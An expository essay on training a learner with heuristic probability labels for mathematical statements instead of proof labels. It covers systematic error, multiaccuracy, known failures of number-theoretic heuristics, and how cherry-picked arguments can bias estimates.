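Suppose a developer can settle m statements, chosen at random from a class with truth rate p, and trains the learner on these proof labels alone. The fraction of true statements among the m varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/m, and this is the learner's average extra squared error. If the developer instead has plenty of heuristic labels with a systematic error of b, the extra error is b². The heuristic labels do better when

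m < p(1 − p)/b²

With p = 0.9 and b = 0.03, the break-even point is 0.09/0.0009 = 100 proof labels. It falls to 9 when b = 0.1 and to 0.56 when b = 0.4, the error in the two-class example. In that example, even one proof label is better than any number of heuristic ones.

These figures are per class, so a learner that distinguishes 10,000 classes would need a million proof labels to match heuristic labels with b = 0.03, unless what it learns about one class helps with the others.

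The comparison also favors proof labels because it assumes they come from a random sample, when settled statements are unrepresentative of mathematics. Suppose 90% of the statements in a class are true, but 97% of the settled ones are. As proof labels accumulate, their average approaches 0.97, which is 0.07 too high, so heuristic labels with an error of 0.03 are better at any m.

### Copying the estimator and improving on it

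A learner that distinguishes every statement has no similar-looking statements to average over, so E[Y − G | x] is just Y − G, and the learner's squared error on the truth equals that of the labels. The learner copies the estimator, including its mistakes. The copy might still be useful if it runs faster or needs no arguments as input, but it is no more accurate.

A more restricted learner can be more accurate than its labels. Among statements with the same features and a systematic error of b, the labels have an average squared error of Var(Y − G | x) + b², while the learner has an error of Var(Y | x) + b². Expanding the variance of the difference shows that the learner is more accurate exactly when

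Var(G | x) > 2 Cov(Y, G | x)

The labels must therefore vary among similar-looking statements for reasons that have little to do with the truth. For example, the estimator that assigns 0s and 1s blindly produces labels that have a covariance of 0 with the truth within each class and a squared error of 0.18, which the learner halves to 0.09.

The learner does worse than its labels if they use relevant information that it lacks. Perfect labels have no error, but a learner that sees only the two classes still has an error of 0.09. The learner also does worse than labels that use such information and are calibrated within each class, because their covariance with the truth equals their variance. Heuristic labels probably fall between blind and calibrated. In the calculation for a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, checking cases moved the estimate towards the truth, but two other valid arguments moved it away.

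Kosoy proves a related result for an idealised learner. Suppose one can efficiently generate questions with estimates of their answers, and that these estimates are approximately unbiased on average. A procedure can then run every program up to a certain length on a large sample of the questions and keep the program whose outputs have the smallest total squared error relative to the estimates. Under suitable limits on program length and running time, this yields an optimal estimator without using any exact answers. The result is encouraging for training on estimates, but it assumes that the estimates are approximately unbiased, and nothing guarantees this for heuristic labels.

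### Counts and densities as targets

The squared-loss formula stays the same when the labels are estimates of quantities. However, the same estimator can look far better on truth values than on quantities. Christiano and colleagues set N to 1 billion and estimate how many of the 1000N whole numbers after e^N are prime. About one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, so the estimate is 1,000. They are confident that the true count lies between 500 and 2,000, though proving it may take an impossible amount of computation.

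The statement "the count is between 500 and 2,000" would get a label of almost exactly 1, because chance would move the count by only about 30 in either direction. An estimator whose counts were always 20% too high would give the statement practically the same label. If the target is the count itself, the learner acquires this fault as an error of 200 on a count of about 1,000. The learner therefore learns more from each label when the targets are quantities, including mistakes that truth values would have hidden.

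When a quantity is near a threshold, truth values are more sensitive to small errors than estimates are. If a circuit outputs 1 on 33/64 of its inputs and the estimate is 30/64, the estimate is off by only 3/64, but someone relying on it would wrongly reject the claim that the circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs.

A learner also cannot use an average count alone to calculate the probability that a statement is true. The uncorrected estimate for twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 was 1.2. If pairs occur independently, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. If they came only in clusters of twelve, and the range had a 10% chance of containing one cluster, the average would still be 1.2 but the probability of at least one pair would be 10%.

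Under squared loss, a few expressions with enormous counts can outweigh the rest of the training set. Using densities or logarithms reduces the imbalance, but a model trained on log counts learns the average logarithm, which is lower than the logarithm of the average count whenever the counts vary.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

Labels without systematic error are labels whose errors nobody can predict from the learner's features. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano and colleagues propose a requirement that sounds much the same: a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They borrow the idea from Bayesian reasoning. Someone who expects to raise an estimate after reading the next argument ought to raise it now. In its simplest form, the principle is

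G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

Here Y can be any quantity, and G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given the argument π. The outer G is the same estimator, applied to its own error.

They develop this into two formal properties. One is iterated estimation, which requires that G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever the set of arguments Π contains the set Π′. In the example with the sixth digits of square roots, the estimate was 90.5 after the computation for √101. Computing the digit of √102, which is 4, lowers the estimate to 90, but before that computation the best estimate of the next estimate should still be 90.5.

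Error orthogonality requires that the error also be uncorrelated, as far as the estimator can tell, with its estimates of other quantities:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

This has to hold for every quantity X and for all sets Π₁ and Π₂ that Π contains. If the result were not 0, adding some multiple of G(X | Π₁) to the estimate of Y should improve it.

Christiano and colleagues see two problems with these properties. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", by recognising when an expression is its own output and returning the required number, without improving its other estimates. The properties are also little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation that follows from them involves estimating an expression that contains the estimator's own code.

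A more serious problem for a learner is that the outer G is itself an estimate, not an average over real statements. An estimator that labels every unsettled statement 0.5 can satisfy the simple form of the principle, because it can compute that its own label is 0.5 and so estimate Y − 0.5 as 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In the two-class example, the same labels carry a penalty of 0.16. The estimator also uses only the arguments it has received, whereas the learner may use any feature of the statement, such as its length or its branch of mathematics.

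### Accuracy over a distribution

Christiano and colleagues also try replacing the outer G with a true average. An estimator f is X-accurate over a distribution of expressions if E[(Y − f)X] = 0, where X is a predictor, typically an easily computed one. It is self-accurate if this holds for X = f, and multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it holds for each of them. If X is 1 for statements in one visible class and 0 for all others, X-accuracy means that the labels' errors average to zero in that class. Multiaccuracy for all the visible classes is therefore equivalent to E[Y − G | x] = 0 for every x.

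What a learner acquires depends on which predictors the set includes. In one of their examples, Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ has the right average and is self-accurate, but its error is 2c₁, so it is not c₁-accurate. If we used it for labels, a learner that sees only c₂ would predict Y as well as if it had trained on Y itself, but a learner that sees only c₁ would learn to output 0 instead of 2c₁, raising its mean squared error from 9 to 13.

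The condition also applies to learners that can use their features only in limited ways. Christiano and colleagues prove that an estimator is multiaccurate exactly when adding a linear combination of the predictors never reduces its squared error. By the same algebra, a learner whose output is a linear combination of the predictors learns the same thing from multiaccurate labels as from truth values.

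Despite this, they reject accuracy as a formal version of their principle, partly for computational reasons. The expected product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0 is a sum over all the ways of pairing the variables, which has more than 650 million terms for n = 20. Adding up only some of the terms gives a self-accurate estimate, but merging two such partial sums by linear regression requires knowing how many terms they share. Computing this number is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Sampling gives an approximate merge, but their algorithm can take exponentially long if the partial sums overlap too much. They conjecture that no efficient method achieves an exactly accurate merge.

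Another reason comes from the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. Regression can merge three simple estimates of the permanent into an accurate one, but the result is sometimes negative even when the matrix has no negative entries. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with one 1 and eight 0s has a permanent of 0, but the merged estimate is about −0.002. A more natural merge for matrices without negative entries multiplies the row-based and column-based estimates and divides by an estimate from the whole matrix. This merge never gives a negative result, but it fails the accuracy conditions.

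For ARC's researchers, perhaps the greatest limitation is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary, since they want estimates that depend only on a state of knowledge. A developer has less reason to worry about this, because the statements the model will have to judge determine the distribution that matters. Slightly negative labels are also harmless under squared loss. The computational barrier remains, though, as does the more basic problem that checking whether labels are X-accurate requires the average of Y times X. A short calculation gives this average for random matrices, but nobody knows Y for open conjectures. ARC has since turned to modelling the statistics of a network's activations.

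### Labels that pass for truth values

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that named multiaccuracy, reached the learner's condition by way of a different question. Dwork and colleagues ask what it means to assign a probability to a one-off event, such as a particular patient surviving for five years. They propose that a good predictor should generate outcomes that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones, and they call this property outcome indistinguishability.

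Someone draws a random mathematical statement and attaches either its actual truth value or the result of a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability G. A test takes the statement and the attached value as input and either accepts or rejects. The simulated values are indistinguishable from the real ones if, for every test in some chosen family, the acceptance rates for the two differ by at most a small number ε.

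Dwork and colleagues show that this version, in which the test is not given G itself, is equivalent to multiaccuracy. Suppose a test accepts with probability A₁ if the attached value is 1 and A₀ if it is 0, where both probabilities can depend on x. Its two acceptance rates then differ by E[(Y − G)(A₁ − A₀)], which is the formula for X-accuracy with X = A₁ − A₀.

We can also choose a test that measures how much squared loss the labels add. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) allows tests to make random choices. Let b = E[Y − G | x], and let the test accept with probability |b| if the attached value is 1 and b is positive, or if the value is 0 and b is negative. Otherwise it rejects. Then A₁ − A₀ = b, so the acceptance rates for real and simulated values differ by the average of b², which equals the added squared loss. In the two-class example,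 the test accepts 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the real values and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the simulated ones, a difference of 0.16. If the labels are indistinguishable from the truth for a family that includes this test, they add at most ε to the learner's squared loss.

A stricter version also gives the test the label as an input. This version is equivalent to multicalibration, which requires the labels to be calibrated within every class. It is the relevant condition for a learner that can compute the labels itself, because G is then one of the learner's features.

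Dwork and colleagues prove that when the tests are circuits of size s, a predictor satisfying either version always exists and needs a circuit of size at most proportional to s/ε², however complicated the truth is. To find this predictor, the learning algorithms they build on need observed outcomes, which in mathematics are proof labels. A heuristic estimator derives its estimates from the definition of an object and never compares them with outcomes. Its labels may still be free of systematic error in a given domain, but number theorists know of heuristic estimates that err in a predictable direction.

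## Where estimates are wrong for a reason

Suppose a training set contains the statement "there are infinitely many primes x for which x + k is also prime" for each k from 1 to 100. The simplest estimate gives N/ln²N pairs up to N for every k, so all 100 statements get a heuristic label of 1. The 50 labels for odd k are wrong. When k is odd, either x or x + k is even, so x has to be 2 and there is at most one pair. That pair is (2, 3) for k = 1 and (2, 5) for k = 3, but there is none for k = 7, because 9 is not prime. For even k, mathematicians expect the statement to be true, though nobody has proved it for any particular k.

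If the heuristic labels are right for even k, a learner that is given the parity of k could reach a squared error of 0 by training on truth values. Training on the heuristic labels instead would make it output 1 for every k, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Extending the set to k = 1,000 would add another 450 wrong labels, and the errors would not cancel because they are all in the same direction.

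Parity is one case of a more general correction, which G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured for any pattern of primes. For a pattern with m members, every prime p contributes a factor of

(1 − ν/p)/(1 − 1/p)ᵐ

where ν is the number of different remainders that the members leave after division by p. As Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, point out, a pattern with ν = p can occur only finitely often, because one of its members is always a multiple of p. The members of x, x + 2, x + 4 leave all three possible remainders after division by 3, so 3, 5, 7 is the only such triple of primes. The members of x, x + 2, x + 6 leave only two of them, and the factors for this pattern multiply to about 2.86. The simplest estimate is N/ln³N for both patterns. It predicts infinitely many triples of a kind that occurs once, and about a third of the conjectured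 number of the other kind.

### Two equations with the same estimate

Christiano and colleagues also apply their method for fourth powers to the equation a³ + b³ = c³. For each a, the chance of a solution with b no larger than a is about 0.26/a. The sum of these chances over all a grows slowly but without limit, so the estimated probability that a solution exists is 1. The method predicts about one solution for a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which is suspicious but not decisive, since it would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

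In fact there are no solutions at all, and an identity helps to explain why. If a³ + b³ = c³, then p³ + q³ = r³, where

p = a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹

q = −a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹

r = 3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶)

If p or q is negative, moving its cube to the other side gives an equation in positive numbers. A single solution would therefore generate a much larger one, which would generate another, without end. Christiano and colleagues add that a more careful analysis shows every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none of any size, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

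The estimate wrongly assumed that the chances for different values of a are independent. An infinite expected number of solutions makes a solution certain only under that assumption. If solutions come in infinite families or not at all, even a tiny chance that one family exists makes the expected number infinite. The correction for common factors lowered the estimate for fourth powers, but it does not help here because multiplying an infinite expected number by 0.61 leaves it infinite.

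This method gives almost the same result for the cubic equation and for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, which Euler conjectured has no solution. The cubic equation has about N² pairs of numbers up to N to try, and the cubes of each pair sum to a cube with probability around 1/N². Euler's equation has about N³ triples, and the fourth powers of each triple sum to a fourth power with probability around 1/N³. In both cases the expected number of solutions rises by a roughly constant amount each time N doubles, so both equations get a label of 1 for having a solution.

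The label is right for Euler's equation. Without corrections for remainders, the expected number of solutions for each d is about 0.1/d, which adds up to about 1.3 for all d up to 422,481, the value of d in the smallest solution. So the estimate was right about both the existence and the rarity of solutions. Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic equation as the unusual case and think that a prediction of very few solutions is typically correct. But the simple calculation doesn't distinguish the two equations, so a developer would have to know about the identity to see which label was wrong.

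### The Cramér model

Many conjectures about primes rely on a random model that Harald Cramér proposed in 1936. In this model, each whole number n from 3 upwards belongs to a random set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. The label for a statement about the primes is then the probability that the statement holds for the random set.

The density 1/ln n has to come from the prime number theorem, because multiplying the probabilities for each divisor does not reliably produce it. A number n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it. If we treat these conditions as independent, the product of the factors (1 − 1/p) is about 1.12/ln n, which is 12% too high. We could just as well include every prime below n, which would halve the product. Banks and colleagues quote Hardy and Littlewood, who thought this enough to show "the unsatisfactory character of the argument".

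Given the right density, the model predicts totals well. The size of the random set up to x almost surely stays within roughly √x of its expected value, and the same claim about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The model does worse on questions that depend on remainders. About a third of the random set is divisible by 3, but the only prime divisible by 3 is 3 itself.

This matters even for plain counts if the intervals are short. Near x = 10¹⁰⁰, an interval of length (ln x)³ contains about 12 million numbers, of which about 53,000 should be prime under the model, give or take 230. The relative size of these fluctuations shrinks toward zero as x grows, so the model assigns probability 1 to the claim that, once x is large enough, all such intervals contain close to the expected number of primes. According to the lecture notes *The distribution of prime numbers*, mathematicians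 widely believed this claim about the primes until the mid-1980s, when Helmut Maier disproved it. He showed that, for any power A above 1, some intervals of length (ln x)ᴬ contain too many primes by at least a fixed percentage, however large x becomes, and others contain too few.

Maier's proof counts the same primes in two ways. Let P be the product of all primes up to some limit, and consider a table whose rows are short intervals starting at multiples of P. The numbers in each column are P apart. If a column's position shares a factor with P, all its numbers do too, and it contains no primes. The remaining columns have equal shares of the primes. The total therefore depends on how many positions in a row share no factor with P, and for suitable row lengths this number differs from its long-run average by a fixed percentage. If every row contained the expected number of primes, the total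 would be different, so some rows must contain more or fewer primes than expected.

*Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) describes the deviations that Maier constructed as extremely small. They are also rare, since Atle Selberg had shown, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all intervals much longer than ln²x contain close to the expected number of primes. A learner trained on counts would therefore lose almost no accuracy by copying the model. But if the learner were trained on truth values, the model's label of 1 for "for all large enough x, the interval of length lnᴬx starting at x contains the expected number of primes to within a factor of 1 + ε" would be wrong for every A above 2, if ε is small enough.

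Similar failures occur outside the primes. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) lists results like Maier's for sums of two squares and several other sequences, and proves a similar result for patterns of primes.

For longer intervals the discrepancy is bigger, this time in the variance of the counts. Montgomery and Soundararajan, in *Primes in short intervals*, give evidence that for intervals of length H among the numbers up to N, with each prime weighted by its logarithm, the variance is about H ln(N/H), while the Cramér model predicts H ln N. At H = √N, the model's variance is twice theirs.

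Andrew Granville repaired Cramér's model by first removing all multiples of small primes and then choosing at random, with a higher probability, from the numbers that remain. His version has the right kind of bias in short intervals. It also predicts that the largest gap between primes up to x is at least about 1.12 ln²x, whereas Cramér's predicts ln²x. In tables up to 10¹⁸, excluding gaps between the first few primes, the largest gap relative to ln²x is the gap of 1,132 after 1,693,182,318,746,371, which is only 0.92 ln²x. Granville's estimate is therefore better justified but further from the available data, and nobody knows which label is closer to the truth.

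### Biases among remainders

In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 seem to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Each kind makes up half of the primes in the long run, so the simplest estimate treats each remainder as a coin toss and gives the statement "among the primes up to x, remainder 3 is ahead" a label of about 0.5. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak found that the statement holds for 99.59% of all x. *Chebyshev's bias for composite numbers with restricted prime divisors* reports this figure and a corresponding 99.90% for remainder 2 over remainder 1 after division by 3. Both percentages give equal weight to each range between successive powers of ten, and both depend on two unproved assumptions, the generalized Riemann hypothesis and a claim that certain zeros are linearly independent. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*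 (2025) derives a similar bias for weighted counts of primes without the second assumption.

In *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016) count 499,829 of the first million primes with a remainder of 1 after division by 3 and 500,170 with a remainder of 2. That lead of 341 is unremarkable, since a million coin tosses would typically produce a difference of around 1,000. It is surprising, though, that remainder 2 is almost always ahead as the count continues. A label of 50% for the proportion of primes with remainder 1 is off by less than 0.02 percentage points, but a label of 0.5 for whether remainder 2 is ahead adds almost 0.25 to the squared loss.

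The bias comes from the squares of primes, which all leave a remainder of 1 after division by 3, except for 9. The formulas that balance the two remainders count both primes and their squares, with each square counted as half a prime. Among the primes up to x, therefore, fewer leave remainder 1 than remainder 2, on average by half the number of primes up to √x. For the first million primes, this average difference is 273, and the observed difference is 341.

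A learner could predict this error from the remainders. *Biases in the Shanks-Renyi Prime Number Race* describes Rubinstein and Sarnak's result, under the same assumptions, that a bias exists only if one of the two remainders can be left by a square number and the other cannot. Odd squares always leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. So remainders 3, 5 and 7 are each usually ahead of 1, but a label of 0.5 is right for 3 against 5.

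Extrapolating the observed lead would also produce a wrong label. *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021) recounts that Littlewood proved the lead switches between remainders 3 and 1 infinitely often. Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán later conjectured that the exceptions make up 0% of all numbers, but Jerzy Kaczorowski refuted this, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

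Consecutive primes have a far larger bias. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so there are 16 possible pairs of last digits for a prime and the next one. If the digits were independent, each pair would occur about 6.25 million times among the first 100 million primes, with chance deviations of around 2,400. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan found that a prime ending in 1 follows another ending in 1 only 4.62 million times, 26% less than expected, and follows one ending in 9 nearly 8 million times, 28% more. All four pairs with a repeated digit are at least 26% rarer than expected.

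Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan use the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture to explain why repeated last digits are rare. They show that the effect is too large to come only from numbers with the other last digits appearing first after each prime. Two primes share a last digit if the gap between them is a multiple of 10, and the conjecture's correction factors for such gaps are slightly low on average. From this they derive a formula in which all 16 pairs become equally common in the limit, but the shortfall for repeated digits shrinks only about as fast as ln ln x/ln x. By their formula, repeats would still be almost 4% too rare among primes up to 10¹⁰⁰.

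The simplest estimate is therefore right about the limit but badly wrong for any number of primes that a computer could list. Among primes up to 10¹², a prime and the next prime both leave a remainder of 1 after division by 3 in 8.600 billion cases. The corrected estimate of 8.630 billion is much closer than the 9.4 billion that equal shares would give.

### Ranks of elliptic curves

In all these cases, mathematicians eventually found out how far the estimate was off, but they still disagree about which estimate to believe for elliptic curves. An elliptic curve over the rational numbers is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Drawing lines through known rational points produces new ones, and the curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, apart from finitely many. Nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily large.

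Park, Poonen and colleagues (2016), in *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves*, represent each curve by a random integer matrix that equals minus its own transpose. The dimension of the matrix's kernel (the vectors it sends to 0) stands for the curve's rank. The size of the matrix depends on the curve's height H, the larger of |4A³| and |27B²|. Poonen (2017), in *Heuristics for the arithmetic of elliptic curves*, explains that few theorems about ranks are available to calibrate such a model, so it must also match known results about other groups attached to the curve.

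Park and colleagues prove that, in the model, the probability of a rank of at least r is about H^(−(r − 1)/24). There are about H^(20/24) curves up to height H, so around H^((21 − r)/24) of them should have a rank of at least r. This number grows with H if r is 20 or less. For r above 21, the expected number of curves of all heights is finite. The statement "only finitely many elliptic curves have a rank above 21" therefore gets a label of 1.

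Experts would have given a developer different labels at different times. In 1950 André Néron called a bound on the rank probable, but from the mid-1960s most experts conjectured that there was none. Park and colleagues suggest that opinion changed because mathematicians found curves of unbounded rank over function fields, where the coefficients are rational functions instead of numbers, and because the record for rational numbers kept rising. By the 2018 revision of their paper, Noam Elkies had found a curve with a rank of at least 28 and an infinite family with ranks of at least 19. Neither result contradicts the model, which allows finitely many exceptions, but an infinite family with ranks of at least 22 would.

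Park and colleagues warn that their heuristic assumes no special families of curves behave differently for arithmetic reasons. They credit Elkies with the objection that the model is not convincing until it predicts how ranks are distributed within special families, since all known curves of high rank come from such families. Mark Watkins, however, reached the same bound of 21 by developing an unrelated heuristic of Granville's, which counts whole-number solutions.

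Similar estimates have already failed because the curves have structure that a random model leaves out. Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg found that if certain lattices were randomly distributed, the ranks in a family of closely related curves would never exceed 8. They knew this was false for some families, because curves with ranks above 8 were known and each belongs to such a family. The matrix model also fails if we naively extend it to number fields, which enlarge the rational numbers by adding roots of polynomials. It again predicts only finitely many curves with a rank above 21. But Tetsuji Shioda proved that the curve y² = x³ + t³⁶⁰ + 1 has rank 68 if t is a variable and the coefficients can be any complex numbers. The points that generate it can be written using only finitely many algebraic numbers. Infinitely many number fields contain those numbers, and over each one, replacing t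 with suitable values gives infinitely many curves with a rank of at least 68, so the label is wrong for all of these fields.

### Errors that do not average out

The failures share a pattern. One fact about parity falsifies the label for every odd k, and the squares of primes tilt the comparison of remainders at almost every x. Suppose the labels in such a family all have the same error b, and each also has an independent random error with variance s². The average of n labels then has an expected squared error of

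b² + s²/n

With b = 0.1 and s = 0.3, this is 0.1 for one label, 0.0109 for a hundred and 0.010009 for ten thousand. More labels shrink the random part but leave the 0.01 that comes from b, so a larger training set brings the learner closer to the wrong value.

The same structure makes such errors easy to repair once somebody understands them. If the developer in the first example replaced the simplest estimate with the Hardy–Littlewood formula, all 50 labels for odd k would change to 0 at once. The formula is extremely accurate for the patterns on which people have tested it. Banks and colleagues cite extensive numerical evidence for twin primes and two kinds of prime triple, supporting an error no larger than about √x. At x = 10¹², that would be an error of at most about a million in a count of nearly two billion twin prime pairs.

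The broader record in number theory is also encouraging, though harder to interpret. Christiano and colleagues expected to find a convincing argument for 75% of Wikipedia's open problems, including about 30% that the Cramér model supports and about 6% that follow from the method used for Fermat's equation. The exceptions were mostly not elementary or were problems they lacked the expertise to assess. Even without the possible bias mentioned earlier, this would be a count of convincing arguments, not of correct predictions.

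The list is also a favourable sample, because mathematicians take the known corrections into account when they decide what to conjecture. Nobody lists "infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime" as an open problem. A program that generates training statements mechanically doesn't make these corrections, and half of its statements about x + k will have an odd k.

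## When the label depends on which arguments were supplied

Correcting a label for parity means giving the estimator one more argument. A heuristic label therefore depends on both the statement and the arguments supplied, so the same statement can have many labels. Christiano and colleagues write that an estimator's output is "only as sophisticated as the arguments that it has been given". In their example, the estimate for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 starts at 90 and reaches the true value, 78, once the estimator has all twenty digits. Two developers who each supplied a different set of ten digits would probably record different labels. Proof labels don't have this problem, because every valid proof of a statement gives it the same label.

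A valid argument can make a label less accurate. Christiano and colleagues consider the sum A + B + C, where each term is +1 or −1 and the estimator has no information about any of them, so it estimates 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. The statement "A + B + C is positive" is false in this case, yet the proof raises its label from 0.5 to 0.75.

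This is just bad luck. Given that A = 1, the proof moves the estimate of the sum closer to the truth in three of the four equally likely combinations of B and C. The expected squared error of the statement's label falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Problems arise when somebody chooses which arguments to supply after seeing how they change the estimate.

### Selected terms

Suppose a sum has 100 terms, of which 55 are +1 and 45 are −1, so the total is 10. If someone computes every term but gives the estimator only the negative ones, the estimate is −45, even though every calculation supplied is correct. The label for "the sum is positive" drops to about 10⁻¹¹, because the estimator treats the other 55 terms as coin tosses and at least 51 of them would have to be +1.

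With infinitely many terms, the estimate can go as far wrong as anyone likes. Christiano and colleagues take the sum

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 without any pattern and s is a constant between 1/2 and 1. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the variance of X is 1 + 1/2²ˢ + 1/3²ˢ + …, which is finite, so the sum almost surely converges. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, however, and the negative terms to minus infinity.

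For s = 2/3, X has a standard deviation of about 1.9. Supplying only the positive terms among the first thousand takes about 500 calculations and raises the estimate to around 14. Doing the same for the first million terms raises it to around 149. Someone else can then bring it as far below zero as they want by supplying enough negative terms. However many terms the estimator has received, further selection can still change the estimate.

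Estimates of finite sums do settle eventually, but this can take a very large number of terms. If a sum has n terms of equal size and a standard deviation of ε, supplying only the terms of one sign shifts the estimate by about ε√n/2. With a million terms, the shift is 500 standard deviations, and the estimate doesn't recover until the estimator has received a large fraction of the terms.

### Debates and provable bounds

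Christiano and colleagues show that having two people compete, one trying to raise the estimate and the other to lower it, can also fail to cancel the bias. They change the example so that f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, which still averages 0. The debaters take turns revealing one term at a time. The debater who wants a high estimate starts with the earliest 2s, since those terms are the largest, and the opponent starts with the earliest −1s.

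The k-th 2 occurs near x = 3k and the k-th −1 near x = 1.5k. The k-th pair of turns therefore changes the estimate by about

2/(3k)ˢ − 1/(1.5k)ˢ = (2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ × 1/kˢ

This is positive for every s below 1, and the total over all k is infinite. For s = 2/3, the estimate is around 5.5 after a thousand pairs of turns and 59 after a million, although X has a standard deviation of only 2.7. A representative sample would contain twice as many −1s as 2s, but equal turns produce the same number of each, which favours the debater whose individual arguments are larger.

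Knowing in advance that the quantity lies within certain bounds doesn't help either. Christiano and colleagues return to signs of +1 and −1 with s = 2/3, and replace any partial sum above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. Their new quantity is the upper limit of these clipped sums, so it provably lies between −1 and 1. If someone supplies terms that add up to −100, the remaining terms have almost no chance of making up the difference, and the estimate is close to −1. If someone then supplies positive terms until the total reaches +100, the estimate moves close to 1, and further terms can keep switching it between the two values forever.

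Truth values are also bounded, so heuristic labels for statements can swing the same way. The label for "X is positive" falls below 0.001 after the first batch of terms and rises above 0.999 after the second.

Christiano and colleagues do not think these examples defeat their project. In their view, an estimate can still be a reasonable belief if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They also think the failures are restricted to "poorly behaved" quantities. A condition like absolute convergence, which requires a sum to stay finite when every term is made positive, might guarantee that estimates settle, but they don't know how to define such a condition for quantities in general. They concede that if cherry-picking could upset the estimate of every quantity, the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments would be in doubt.

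Their reply is plausible for counts, whose terms are all 0 or 1. The uncorrected estimate for twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 was 1.2, and the true count is four. If someone supplies only those four, the estimate becomes 4 plus about 1.1 for the unchecked numbers. It can't exceed the true count by more than the original estimate. But a guarantee that the estimate will eventually settle is a weak one for a training label. If someone supplies only the 96 or so numbers that don't start a pair, the label for "there is at least one pair" drops from about 70% to 5%, even though the statement is true.

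### Keeping the arguments with the labels

An estimator cannot correct for selection by itself, because it receives only the arguments and no information about how they were chosen. If we know that somebody chose an argument because it gave the highest estimate, we should take into account that they found nothing stronger. The developer knows how the arguments were chosen, so the safeguards have to be part of how the dataset is made.

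The most useful safeguard is to fix the rule for finding arguments before seeing any results. In the example with s = 2/3, supplying the first thousand terms leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 0.55, while supplying only the positive terms among them leaves an error of around 14. The larger error comes from withholding calculations after seeing their results. Stopping early does no harm in this example as long as every computed term is supplied, because the remaining terms are still coin tosses regardless of why the developer stopped.

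Such a rule is harder to write for arguments about structure, like the one about parity. A mathematician who believes a conjecture may well keep looking until they find an argument that supports it. A developer could instead run the same checks on every statement, such as remainders after division by each prime up to 50 and a fixed set of algebraic identities, with the same limit on computation. Requiring one argument for each side would not be neutral, as the debate example shows.

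The dataset should also store the arguments behind each label. When someone discovers a new argument, the developer can add it to the stored ones and run the estimator again. If the developer had kept only the labels, they would have to work out which ones relied on the assumption that the new argument showed to be mistaken. The new labels must replace the old ones, because a model trained on both would learn their average.

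Some labels will get worse when the developer updates them, as A + B + C did. That alone is no reason to reject the new argument, since a developer who kept only the revisions they liked would be selecting arguments again.

### Whether a best label exists

If new arguments can always change a label, it is unclear what the changes should be leading to. Christiano and colleagues define one candidate. Imagine that an opponent of a statement φ supplies any set of arguments, after which a supporter may add any others. The inf-sup value is the lowest level at which the opponent can hold the estimate:

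inf sup Ẽ(φ) = inf over π₁, …, πₙ of sup over πₙ₊₁, …, πₘ of Ẽ(φ, π₁, …, πₘ)

The sup-inf value reverses the order, with the supporter going first. It can't exceed the inf-sup value, because the estimate from both sides' arguments together must respect both limits. If the two values are equal, their common value is a natural choice for the best label. For "X is positive" in the example with selected terms, the sup-inf value is 0 and the inf-sup value is 1. Whoever goes last wins, so this statement has no best label in that sense.

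Christiano and colleagues call a statement heuristically plausible if its inf-sup value is above 0, which means that no set of arguments can rule it out for good. An estimator is sound if every true statement is plausible. This requirement is harder to meet than it may seem, because "for all n" statements usually start at 0. A sound estimator therefore requires every true statement of this kind to have an argument that explains why its instances hold. They summarise this as "everything happens for a reason". They doubt that anyone could prove an interesting estimator sound, because the proof would have to rule out grand coincidences.

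An estimator can also be sound for trivial reasons. One that never assigns 0 without a disproof is sound if its proof system is sound, so a developer can get soundness by replacing every heuristic label of 0 with 0.01, without explaining anything. An estimator that always follows the longest argument is also sound, because a supporter can always write a longer one.

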